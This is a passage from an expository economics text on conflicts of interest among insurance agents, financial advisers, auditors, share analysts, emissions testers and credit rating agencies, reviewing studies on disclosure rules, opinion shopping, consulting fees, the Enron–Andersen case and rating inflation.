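Agents agreed with customers even when correcting them would have paid better. When a customer believed term insurance was the right product but needed help with saving, the agent could have argued for the product with the higher commission. Anagol and colleagues suggest that contradicting a customer puts the sale at risk, so an agent weighs the size of the commission against the chance of earning it. Unlike Prendergast's yes man, these agents agreed with the customer to close a sale.

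Agents agreed with customers and still earned their usual commission. They mostly proposed a term policy on top of a whole life policy rather than in place of one, and the total premium hardly changed. The combination made little sense for a customer who wanted only cheap protection.

Some of the bad advice may have come from ignorance. One agent told a shopper that term insurance was "not for women", another said that only government employees could have it, and a third described a whole life policy as term insurance. The published version of the study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), adds a survey of agents and attributes poor advice both to commissions and to agents' limited knowledge of the products, so removing commissions would fix only part of the problem.

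More knowledgeable shoppers got somewhat better advice. Those who said they were familiar with the main types of policy were about 10 percentage points more likely to have term insurance included in the recommendation, though this estimate is imprecise. They were no more likely to be recommended term alone. Competition helped in one situation, when a shopper needed term insurance but had heard whole life praised. Naming a rival agent rather than a friend as the source of that praise raised the chance that the agent would include term by about 10 points, apparently because correcting a rival let the agent look more competent.

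### Financial advisers and a good portfolio

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, also used trained shoppers, with financial advisers in the United States. They varied the investments the shoppers already held. Some shoppers brought portfolios that chased recent high returns, a habit that suits an adviser who earns more when clients trade or buy expensive funds. Others held a lot of stock in their own employer, which gave advisers a chance to correct a mistake that didn't benefit them. Some held diversified index funds with very low fees, a good portfolio that advisers could leave alone.

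The advisers generally failed to correct mistakes and often reinforced those that served their own interests. They encouraged shoppers to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on shoppers who started with the cheap, well-diversified portfolio. In India, the agents had often gone along with a customer's belief that cost them commission, but these advisers argued against a sound choice. The difference may be that they stood to earn almost nothing by agreeing with a shopper who already owned cheap index funds.

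Both studies define good advice with some care. A larger study for the European Commission, covering 1,200 visits to advisers in 27 countries, shows why this matters. It rated the advice unsuitable almost 60% of the time. But as Anagol and colleagues point out, it counted any recommendation of equities or mutual funds as too risky, although under standard theory most investors should hold some equities. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of commissions.

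### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure is the most popular remedy for conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts includes it. Disclosure is inexpensive and lets everyone continue as before.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test the effect of disclosing an adviser's incentive. One participant, the estimator, saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned more the closer her guess was to its value. Another, the adviser, could study the jar up close and suggest a figure to her. In one version, the adviser also earned more if she guessed accurately. In two others, he earned more if she guessed high, and the researchers told the estimator this in only one of them.

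Advisers who earned more when the estimator guessed accurately suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when she guessed high suggested about $20 when she did not know of their incentive, and about $24 when she did. Disclosure thus roughly doubled the exaggeration, from about $3.50 to about $7.50 above what the first group suggested.

The estimators were more sceptical when they knew of the adviser's incentive. Their guesses were about $6 below the advice, compared with a little over $3 when they did not know. But the advice was $4 higher with disclosure, so their guesses averaged about $18 instead of $17. Estimators earned less with disclosure, and advisers earned more.

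The sophisticated listeners in Ottaviani's model could correct for exaggeration because they knew how large it was. The estimators learned that their adviser had a reason to exaggerate but not how much he would, and they could not know that the disclosure itself would make him exaggerate more.

### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to mark down his figure may raise it to compensate. He may also feel that exaggerating is less wrong because the listener has been warned and can look after herself. Psychologists call this moral licensing. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both mechanisms in further experiments and found that each could lead advisers to give more biased advice. They also found that people's tendency to discount biased advice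 too little was partly corrected by showing them biased and unbiased advice side by side.

In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted his advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. A patient who turns down a referral after her doctor has mentioned his financial interest can appear to be accusing him of corruption. She may also feel that he has asked her for a favour. They also found that the pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they had a chance to change their minds later.

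Given these findings, requiring the adviser to disclose his commission in person, just before the customer signs, is close to the worst way to design a disclosure rule. A notice from a regulator, followed by a few days to cancel, would give the customer the same information with less embarrassment.

Advisers in laboratory experiments usually meet each listener only once, while real advisers want repeat business. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave the advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They report that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The Indian evidence only weakly supports the claim about competition, since most agents there gave poor advice even after hearing of a rival.

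### When disclosure improves advice

Disclosure does not backfire in every experiment. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge studies in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm. All three give advisers a reason to exaggerate less, which the original coin-jar experiment lacked. Feedback lets listeners learn how much the adviser exaggerates, and sanctions punish exaggeration. Norms can change what disclosure means to the adviser. Sah reported in 2019 that disclosure made advice less biased in settings that stressed putting clients first, apparently because it reminded advisers of that duty.

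Cain and Banker doubt that the favourable results carry over to ordinary life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain co-wrote the 2005 study, so he is defending his own finding, but the objection is serious. A patient whose surgeon sincerely believes in the operation he recommends has no lie to detect, and a disclosure tells her little about how much his income has shaped his belief.

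Sah and Loewenstein showed in 2014 that advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict of interest often turned it down if they could, so that they had none to report. Advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not refuse, because the researchers had fixed their pay. Disclosure may therefore do more good by discouraging advisers from accepting commissions than by warning customers about them.

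From 1 July 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, which invest the savings part of the premium in shares. The total charges were already public, so the rule revealed only how much of them went to the agent. Anagol and colleagues sent shoppers to ask agents about these policies before and after the change. The share of agents recommending one fell at once from between 80% and 90% in a typical week to between 40% and 65%.

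The mix of agents differed between the two periods, and the drop was clear only among agents selling for government-owned insurers. After controlling for the type of insurer, the meeting place and the individual shopper, the estimated drop was 19 percentage points. The change came suddenly at the date of the rule, so a gradual loss of interest in unit-linked policies is unlikely to explain it.

Like Sah and Loewenstein's advisers, the agents avoided disclosing a commission, but they did so by recommending whole life policies, whose commissions were higher and still hidden. They recommended term insurance no more often than before. Customers who asked about commissions fared no better than those who did not. Anagol and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules need to cover all the products an agent could substitute for one another.

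Disclosing a price seems to help customers more reliably than disclosing a commission, though the evidence on price disclosure is mixed. Anagol and colleagues cite a study by Bertrand and Morse in which borrowers took fewer payday loans after seeing what the fees would add up to over time. They also cite a study in which clear fee summaries only slightly improved the choices of university staff and business students among index funds. A borrower can compare a dollar total with what the loan is worth to her, but if she learns that her broker earns a commission, she still has to guess how much it has changed his advice.

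## Auditors who fear losing a client or its other business

An auditor earns the same fee whatever opinion it gives, but the company it examines has a large say in whether to hire it again next year. An unfavorable opinion therefore puts later fees at risk, along with any consulting work the company buys from the same firm.

### Why an existing client is worth keeping

Linda DeAngelo set out the standard account in two papers in 1981. According to the summary in *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023), a new auditor has to spend money learning a client's business, and the client also incurs costs when it changes auditors. An incumbent auditor has already paid to learn the business, so it can charge more than a year's audit costs it without losing the client to a rival. The resulting yearly profit, called a quasi-rent,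 lasts only as long as the client stays.

Suppose that a routine audit costs the auditor $3 million a year. A new auditor would spend another $1.5 million in its first year on learning the client's systems, and the change would cost the client $700,000 in staff time. The incumbent charges $3.2 million and makes $200,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that profit is worth

$200,000 / 0.10 = $2 million.

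A rival that won the contract would make the same profit from its second year on, so it is willing to lose up to $2 million in the first. Its first audit would cost it $4.5 million, so it bids $2.5 million. Changing auditors would then cost the client $3.2 million for the year, including $700,000 of its own costs. The incumbent charges the same amount, which is the most it can charge without losing the client.

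DeAngelo rejected critics' fear that an auditor would be easy to pressure if it had to recover the loss from such a low first bid. After the first year, the $2 million is lost whether or not the client stays, so it gives the auditor no reason to distort a report. The future profits from keeping the client do give it a reason, and they would exist even if a rule banned low first bids.

### When shading a report pays

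DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the chance, in the market's eyes, that the auditor will both discover a material error in the accounts and report it. Discovery depends on skill and effort. Reporting depends on what the auditor stands to lose either way. In a simple version of her argument, an auditor who has found something that management wants left out gains by shading the report if

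added chance of dismissal × value of the client > chance of exposure × loss if exposed.

Suppose an auditor would lose $2 million if dismissed, and reporting bad news raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points. Reporting it then has an expected cost of $1 million. If softening the report carries a 5% chance of being exposed and losing $10 million, its expected cost is $500,000, half as much. An auditor who cared only about money would soften the report.

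The table varies the client but keeps the 50 points and the 5% the same. The last column shows how large the loss from exposure must be for honesty to be more profitable.

| Client | Value of the client | Cost of honesty | Loss needed to deter shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only, profit of $200,000 a year | $2 million | $1 million | $20 million |
| Audit and consulting, profit of $500,000 a year | $5 million | $2.5 million | $50 million |
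| Audit only, but the client has a 40% chance of failing each year | $240,000 | $120,000 | $2.4 million |

An auditor is much more tempted to do a small favour for a healthy client than to lie for one that is likely to fail. The auditor has little to gain from lying for a failing client, and the chance of exposure is well above 5%, because creditors and their lawyers go through a bankrupt company's accounts.

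### Large firms and their local offices

DeAngelo thought that large audit firms had more to lose from being caught shading a report. Suppose a firm has a hundred other clients, each worth $2 million in future profit. A scandal that drove away one in ten would cost it $20 million, so a 5% chance of scandal has an expected cost of $1 million, just enough to offset the gain from shading. A firm with four other clients would lose only $800,000 in the same scandal, an expected cost of $40,000. She concluded that the size of an audit firm is a good guide to its independence.

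A partner in a local office, rather than the audit firm as a whole, decides what to report. In a firm with a thousand equal partners, a $20 million loss costs each of them $20,000. The partner who runs the audit may lose far more than that if his one big client leaves. Reynolds and Francis (2000) report in *Does Size Matter?* that the largest client of each Big Five audit firm made up less than 0.2% of the firm's business, measured by the sales of the companies it audited. Within a local office, the average client made up about 8%, and some offices had only one listed client. Australian guidance at the time suggested that no client should supply more than about 15% of an office's fees.

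Reynolds and Francis then tested whether offices were more lenient with the clients that mattered most to them. They studied 2,439 American companies that had reported a loss or spent more cash than they earned in 1996. An auditor with substantial doubt that a company can survive another year must say so in a "going-concern" opinion, which managers dread because it can frighten off lenders. Clients that were large relative to the office auditing them were somewhat more likely to get one, after allowing for their finances. In a broader sample, the accounting of large clients was also less unusual. Reynolds and Francis suggest that offices fear lawsuits and lost reputation more than lost fees. They point out that a claim for a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would have exceeded the yearly global revenue of any Big Five firm.

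It would be easier to accept this result if the measure of a client's importance were better.

The measure uses the logarithm of sales, so a client with $1 billion in sales counts only one and a half times as much as one with $10 million, though its fees are surely several times larger. The measure therefore reflects how few clients an office has more than how much the office depends on any one of them. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five, sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) while the agency was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. He wrote that he had found no evidence that large fees made auditors lenient.

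### Changing auditors to get a better opinion

A company that expects an unfavorable opinion from its auditor can look for a different auditor. American researchers in the 1990s concluded that this "opinion shopping" did not work, because a new auditor's first opinion was generally no better than the old auditor's last one. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, explains why that comparison is misleading.

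A company that got a clean opinion last year and whose finances have since worsened might have an 80% chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 50% chance if it changes. Changing cuts its risk by 30 percentage points. But half of the companies in this position that change still get an unfavourable opinion, so they seem to have gained nothing compared with last year. A company can also shop successfully by keeping its auditor, if that auditor is the more lenient one, and the older studies ignored every company that kept its auditor.

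In a 2000 study of UK companies, Lennox instead estimated what opinion each company would probably have received if it had kept its auditor and if it had changed auditors. The difference between the two estimates strongly predicted which companies changed auditors. When he left out the companies that had kept their auditors, he wrongly found no opinion shopping, as the American researchers had.

British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors, so opinion shopping might have been limited to Britain. American companies have to tell the SEC promptly about a change and about recent disagreements with the departing auditor, and their share prices tend to fall when they disclose such a disagreement. Lennox applied his method to data on American companies from 1996 to 1998 and found opinion shopping there too. He estimated that it motivated 17% of auditor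 dismissals.

These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because the company waited until it could predict the auditor's opinion or wanted to leave the new auditor less time to find problems. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the accounts, were less likely to approve of these dismissals. After a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave. They may have resigned in protest or management may have pushed them out, but either way the company lost the directors most willing to object.

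Jong-Hag Choi and three colleagues later studied about 3,560 distressed American companies, according to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). They estimated that 57% had shopped for opinions. Of the shoppers, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the rest. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions beforehand, compared with 19% of the others.

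The 57% figure probably overstates deliberate shopping. Choi and his colleagues counted a company as a shopper if it kept or changed its auditor in line with whichever choice their model rated as better for avoiding a going-concern opinion. A company that kept its auditor out of habit could easily be counted. Their evidence on misstated accounts is harder to dismiss, because they did not use misstatements to identify shoppers. Shoppers that changed auditors had more misstatements than non-shoppers, but shoppers that kept their auditors did not.

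A new auditor may give way more easily because companies looking for a lenient auditor find one. Choi and his colleagues report that firms that took on many such clients also did poorer audits for their other clients. This explanation is likelier than the suggestion that a new auditor gives way because it has yet to recover its start-up costs. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with DeAngelo's point that money already spent shouldn't matter, since in her model the client's future business is worth as much in the tenth year as in the second.

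Opinion shopping may work differently in different countries. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies got better opinions by changing audit firms but not by changing the partner within a firm. Earlier research in China had found that changing the partner could lead to a better opinion.

### Consulting fees

By DeAngelo's reasoning, an auditor that also sells consulting to a client has more to lose by offending it. The use of auditors' nonaudit services grew by 26% a year between 1993 and 1999, against 9% for audits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. In November 2000 the SEC barred auditors from selling some nonaudit services to their audit clients and made companies disclose what they paid. The SEC had relied on data suggesting that about a quarter of audit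 clients bought nonaudit services, but the first disclosures showed that more than 95% did, and that the average company spent about half of its total fees on them.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used those disclosures to look for signs that managers at 3,074 companies had adjusted their reported profits. Companies that paid high consulting fees were less likely to fall just short of analysts' forecasts and more likely to meet them or beat them by a cent a share. Companies in the highest quarter, ranked by the share of fees that went on consulting, were 8% more likely to meet or just beat the forecast than those in the lowest quarter.

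High payers also had larger "discretionary accruals". Accruals are the gap between a company's reported profit and the cash it took in, and discretionary accruals are the part that a statistical model of the industry doesn't explain. A manager can create discretionary accruals by booking a sale early, often without breaking any accounting rule.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no link between an auditor's willingness to issue a going-concern opinion and its consulting fees, audit fees or total fees.

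Both results can be true, because the two groups studied different favours. An auditor who lets a healthy client book a sale early keeps a valuable customer and runs little risk, since the treatment may be within the rules. An auditor who withholds a going-concern opinion protects a client that may not exist next year, and if the company fails, people will ask why the auditor gave no warning. In the table above, the healthy client with consulting work is worth about twenty times as much as the failing one.

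The measures are also poor. A company that is buying a rival or replacing its computer systems will hire consultants and have unusual accruals, whatever its auditor does. Ashbaugh and colleagues (2003), one of the studies that Quick and colleagues review, found that higher consulting fees were associated with larger accruals overall but not with larger profit-raising accruals, the kind a manager under pressure would usually want. The share of fees that goes to consulting is also a weak sign of dependence, because a tiny client can spend two-thirds of the fees it pays its auditor on consulting and still be too small to matter to the audit firm.

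Going-concern opinions are rare, so studies of them can easily miss a real effect. Lim and Tan's *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises this concern about the studies that found none. An auditor may also be right not to issue a warning if its advice helped rescue the company. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors with higher consulting fees issued fewer but more accurate going-concern opinions, which fits the profession's claim that auditors can use what consultants learn.

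Later research has not settled the matter. Of the 19 studies of going-concern warnings that Quick and colleagues list, ten found no link with consulting fees, four found that higher fees went with fewer warnings, and five had mixed results. Their full review of 124 studies found no clear proof that consulting makes audits worse, and tax work looks less troubling than other services. But investors generally trust an audit less when the auditor earns large consulting fees.

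Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando argue that the earlier research designs were biased against finding harm, and report stronger evidence of it. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, found that higher consulting fees reduced going-concern opinions around 2002, when restatements of accounts were also higher. The average effect is probably small, but an average over thousands of ordinary audits is a poor guide to the audit of a very large client with very bad accounts.

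### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, was a client that Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had reason to fear losing. Enron reported paying Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work for the year 2000. Andersen also did some of Enron's internal auditing. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, criticised the board for allowing this.

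In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, who also earned money from a partnership that did business with Enron. They estimated that fees could reach $100 million a year and decided that Andersen could manage the risks, according to Fox News (2015). CNN Money (2002) reports that, according to an internal e-mail, the fees were a primary consideration. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that the money had made the firm less vigilant.

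Carl Bass, a specialist in the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001, after Enron complained about him. In October Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. The SEC began an inquiry, and David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, organised the disposal of Enron documents. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

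Andersen had worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, so Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 0.6% of it. By DeAngelo's argument about size, the firm had strong reason to refuse, because it could lose all its other clients if exposed, as it eventually did. The partners may have thought exposure very unlikely. Duncan's incentives differed from the firm's because his career depended largely on Enron. The case shows that the risk of a huge loss from exposure doesn't always deter a large firm, though a single case can't establish how much the fees mattered.

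Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which included a ban on auditors selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Such a ban would have removed much of the $27 million Enron paid for other services, but Enron could still have taken the $25 million audit fee elsewhere.

### Share analysts and emissions testers

Investment banks face a similar temptation. A bank earns a large fee for underwriting a company's first sale of shares to the public, and its analysts then tell investors whether to buy them. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared "buy" recommendations from the underwriter's analysts with those from analysts at other firms. The shares that underwriters' analysts recommended did worse than the others before the recommendation, when it was made and afterwards.

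If underwriters recommended their clients' shares because they knew the companies better, those recommendations should have done better than independent ones. Another explanation, harder to rule out, is that companies choose the bank whose analysts sincerely think most highly of them, which would produce the same pattern without any pressure. Michaely and Womack conclude that the recommendations were biased. Share prices rose less after an underwriter's recommendation than after an independent one, so investors discounted the underwriters' recommendations, but not enough.

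The New York garages that test vehicle emissions have much less at stake with each customer than auditors do, but the condition for shading still explains much of their behavior. According to figures from Bennett and colleagues, a garage that fails a car like the Jeep Grand Cherokee loses up to about $120 in repair profit the next year, more than four times the test fee.

Competition made the garages more lenient because a garage with a rival nearby is more likely to lose a customer it annoys, but no more likely to be exposed for leniency. Audit firms may respond in the same way. The Trusted Professional, a publication of New York's society of certified public accountants, reports a study in which more competition between audit firms was associated with more opinion shopping by their clients.

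## Choosing the most favourable rater

A company that wants a more lenient auditor has to dismiss its current one, which outsiders can see. A bond seller can seek a favourable rating less visibly, by asking several credit rating agencies for an opinion and publishing only those it likes. The three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, grade the risk that a borrower won't pay, on a scale from AAA down to D in steps called notches. Many pension funds are allowed to buy only "investment-grade" bonds (BBB− or better), and banks and insurers have to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a difference of one notch can determine who is able to buy. Under the issuer-pays model, the seller of the bond (the issuer) pays for the rating, and investors use it for free.

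### Honest raters and biased ratings

Shopping biases published ratings even if every rater is honest. Suppose that two raters assess the same bond, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. The better of the two ratings equals their average plus half the gap between them. Their average is right on average, but the gap is 2/√π, or 1.13 notches, on average. If the issuer publishes only the better rating, it is therefore too high by

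½ × 1.13 = 0.56 notches.

With three raters to choose from, the figure is 0.85. The table continues the calculation, with errors in standard deviations. Its third column is for a bond whose true quality is one standard deviation below AAA.

| Ratings obtained | Average overstatement in the best one | Chance that the bond gets at least one AAA | Error variance of the best rating, after correcting for the bias | Error variance if investors see every rating |
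|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% | 0.34 | 0.10 |

Investors who know that the issuer asked two raters can subtract 0.56 from the published rating. They still know less than if they had seen both ratings, because the discarded one also contained information. Investors who don't know how many raters the issuer asked can't tell how much to subtract.

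Raters who use the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the issuer has a narrower range of ratings to choose from. If the correlation between two raters' errors is 0.75, the bias falls by half, to 0.28.

### Why complexity makes shopping worse

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp built a model in 2009 around the observation that raters disagree more about complicated assets. The cost of a rating shows why this matters. In 2008 S&P's minimum fee for rating a corporate issuer's debt was $67,500, according to Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* Suppose that a second rating costs that much and that each extra notch is worth $200,000 to the issuer. Asking a second rater raises the best available rating by 0.56 standard deviations on average, so it pays only if

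0.56 × standard deviation × $200,000 > $67,500,

which requires a standard deviation of at least 0.6 notches. For a plain corporate bond with a standard deviation of 0.2, the second rating would bring in about $23,000, and the issuer won't bother. For a complicated security with a standard deviation of 1, it would bring in $113,000. The bias is therefore zero for simple assets and appears once they are complicated enough, although no rater has lowered its standards.

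The model depends on investors not allowing for the shopping. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) cites Sangiorgi and Spatt's result that if issuers had to disclose which raters they had approached, investors could work out what the missing ratings implied. But an issuer could learn a good deal without approaching a rater. Before the financial crisis, the agencies let banks use their rating software for free, so a bank often knew the probable result before it asked for a rating.

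### Raters who inflate to win the business

Agencies may also inflate ratings to please the issuer. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model a rater that earns its fee only if the issuer likes the proposed rating enough to buy it. An inflated rating brings in the fee now, but if the bond fails, the rater may lose investors' trust and future business.

Suppose the fee is $500,000, the future business is worth $5 million, and a bad bond has a 15% chance of failing. Inflating its rating then has an expected cost of $750,000, which is more than the fee, so the rater stays honest. In a boom, when the chance of failure falls to 5%, the expected cost is only $250,000, and the rater gains by inflating the rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore predict that agencies understate risk more in booms than in recessions.

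Bolton and colleagues also assume that some investors trust ratings completely. Like the naive listeners in Ottaviani's model, these investors make the bias profitable because they overpay for a bond with an inflated rating.

Competition between raters can do harm in two ways. In the model, a market with two raters is less efficient than one with a single rater, even if every rater follows the same policy, because the issuer has two chances to get a rating that impresses trusting investors. A rival can also make raters less honest. If it takes half of the $5 million in future business, inflating a rating in normal times costs $375,000 instead of $750,000, and the $500,000 fee becomes worth the risk. This second argument fails if competition also halves the fee, so it depends on whether a new rater takes business from the old one or forces down its prices.

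The agencies have long replied that their reputation is worth more to them than any fee. S&P's position in 2007 was that "reputation is more important than revenues", according to an analyst quoted by Becker and Milbourn. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled this defence in *Rating the raters* and found that it holds only if the agency earns enough of its income from work other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough. Investors trust its ratings most at that point, so it can charge the most for an inflated one.

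By 2005 credit rating agencies were earning 2.5 times as much from structured finance, which turns pools of loans into securities, as from corporate bonds. A study summarised in the Review of Finance found that ratings were most optimistic for the type of debt that brought in the most revenue. But only a few types of debt can be compared, and some are harder to rate than others, so the pattern could be explained by honest error as well as by greed.

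### When S&P began charging issuers

Until the early 1970s, investors paid for bond ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

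The average rise, about a fifth of a rating category, lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general change in the economy can't explain the rise. But a higher rating may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examines the two switches and argues that paying for a rating gave issuers a way to share private information. The agencies that charged issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default, and their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher later profits.

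Both accounts explain why ratings rose, but they differ on whether the increase was justified. Better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, so it explains an average increase only if the agencies had been too pessimistic before or if issuers mostly shared good news. The increase was concentrated among high-paying issuers, which favours the conflict-of-interest account, though large issuers may also have had more private information to share. The early evidence therefore shows that payment by issuers raised their ratings, but it doesn't show that investors were worse off.

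### Fitch's growth

Fitch was a minor agency until a series of mergers between 1997 and 2000. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. The growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the years after 2000, Fitch's share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea, road and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study what happened to Moody's and S&P's ratings where competition increased most.

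Ratings rose as Fitch's share grew. A 14-percentage-point increase in its share was associated with a one-notch rise for about one company in five, or one in nine after allowing for each company's own characteristics. Ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was large.

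This isn't evidence of shopping, because Moody's and S&P rated practically every taxable corporate bond sold to the American public, whether or not the issuer paid. An issuer could add a Fitch rating but couldn't suppress the other two. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the profits the older agencies expected from a good reputation, and so gave them less reason to protect it.

Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in some other way. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its market share in 1995 alone. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used a different correction for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The effect Becker and Milbourn found was modest, and it is hard to rely on heavily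 because it disappears under another reasonable method.

Competition does not always lower quality. Becker and Milbourn cite one study in which ratings of insurers became more informative after S&P entered a market dominated by one agency, and another in which competition improved share analysts' forecasts. Analysts get their income indirectly from the investors who use their research, and their forecasts can be checked within months, whereas it may take 20 years to learn whether a bond's first rating was right.

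### Ratings of complex debt

The models of ratings shopping and rating inflation fit complex debt better than corporate bonds. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) holds a pool of loans or bonds and divides the income among several classes of securities, called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and the top tranche last, so the top tranche can be safer than the average loan in the pool. The seller wants as much of the CDO as possible to be rated AAA because investors accept the lowest interest on AAA tranches.

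*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 to compare the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the agency's own model with the share that the agency rated AAA. The agency adjusted the model's result upwards in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment was 12.1% of the CDO. The adjustments were largest for the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, where the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%.

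An analyst may have good reasons to overrule a model, such as an experienced manager or an insurance policy that the model ignores, but neither explained the adjustments. The agency also later downgraded the CDOs with the largest adjustments more than the others, when they should have done at least as well if the analysts had known something useful. Most of the agency's AAA ratings met only its published default standard for AA until April 2007, when the practice abruptly changed.

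In a second study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two departments of one agency. The department that rated new CDOs used more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them afterwards, and the two had different financial incentives. Both studies make innocent error a less plausible explanation, but neither can show what the analysts were thinking.

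Griffin, Nickerson and Tang then asked whether issuers were choosing among honest raters or the raters were relaxing their standards to please issuers. If the raters were honest, a CDO tranche with a AAA from both Moody's and S&P should be safer than one with a AAA from only one of them. Investors in the 2,790 CDOs studied evidently believed this, since they accepted lower interest on tranches with two ratings, but those tranches performed worse than tranches with one.

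For 716 of the CDOs, Griffin and colleagues could see the assumptions that each agency had used. Moody's and S&P's estimates of the chance of default differed by 30% on average. Together with their other disagreements, this was enough to change the size of the AAA tranche by about a tenth. Yet when both agencies rated a tranche, if either gave it a AAA, the other nearly always did too. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own result upwards by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient, Moody's adjusted by about half as much. After the crash, each agency made its heaviest downgrades to the CDOs that it had originally judged riskier than its rival had.

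The way agencies responded to a rival's leniency is the best evidence that raters gave way, because that leniency is no guide to the quality of the loans. Eric Kolchinsky, who managed a CDO team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis about the pressure. After he refused a deal he thought questionable, the banker went to another agency and "received the two AAA ratings he was looking for".

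In contrast, *The Credit Rating Crisis*, by Benmelech and Dlugosz, found that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if issuers had dropped the stricter agencies. Many of the worst downgrades came after that date, so evidence from a longer period deserves more weight. Raters give in to issuers because issuers can shop for ratings, and a market can easily contain both shopping and lenient rating.

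### Large clients

A rating agency should be most reluctant to offend the issuers that bring it the most work, for the same reason that auditors value an established client. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested this on 1,404 deal-agency pairs from 1999 to 2011. They converted each agency's ratings of a deal's tranches into the extra interest that investors usually demand for such ratings, then compared this with how much business the agency did with the issuer.

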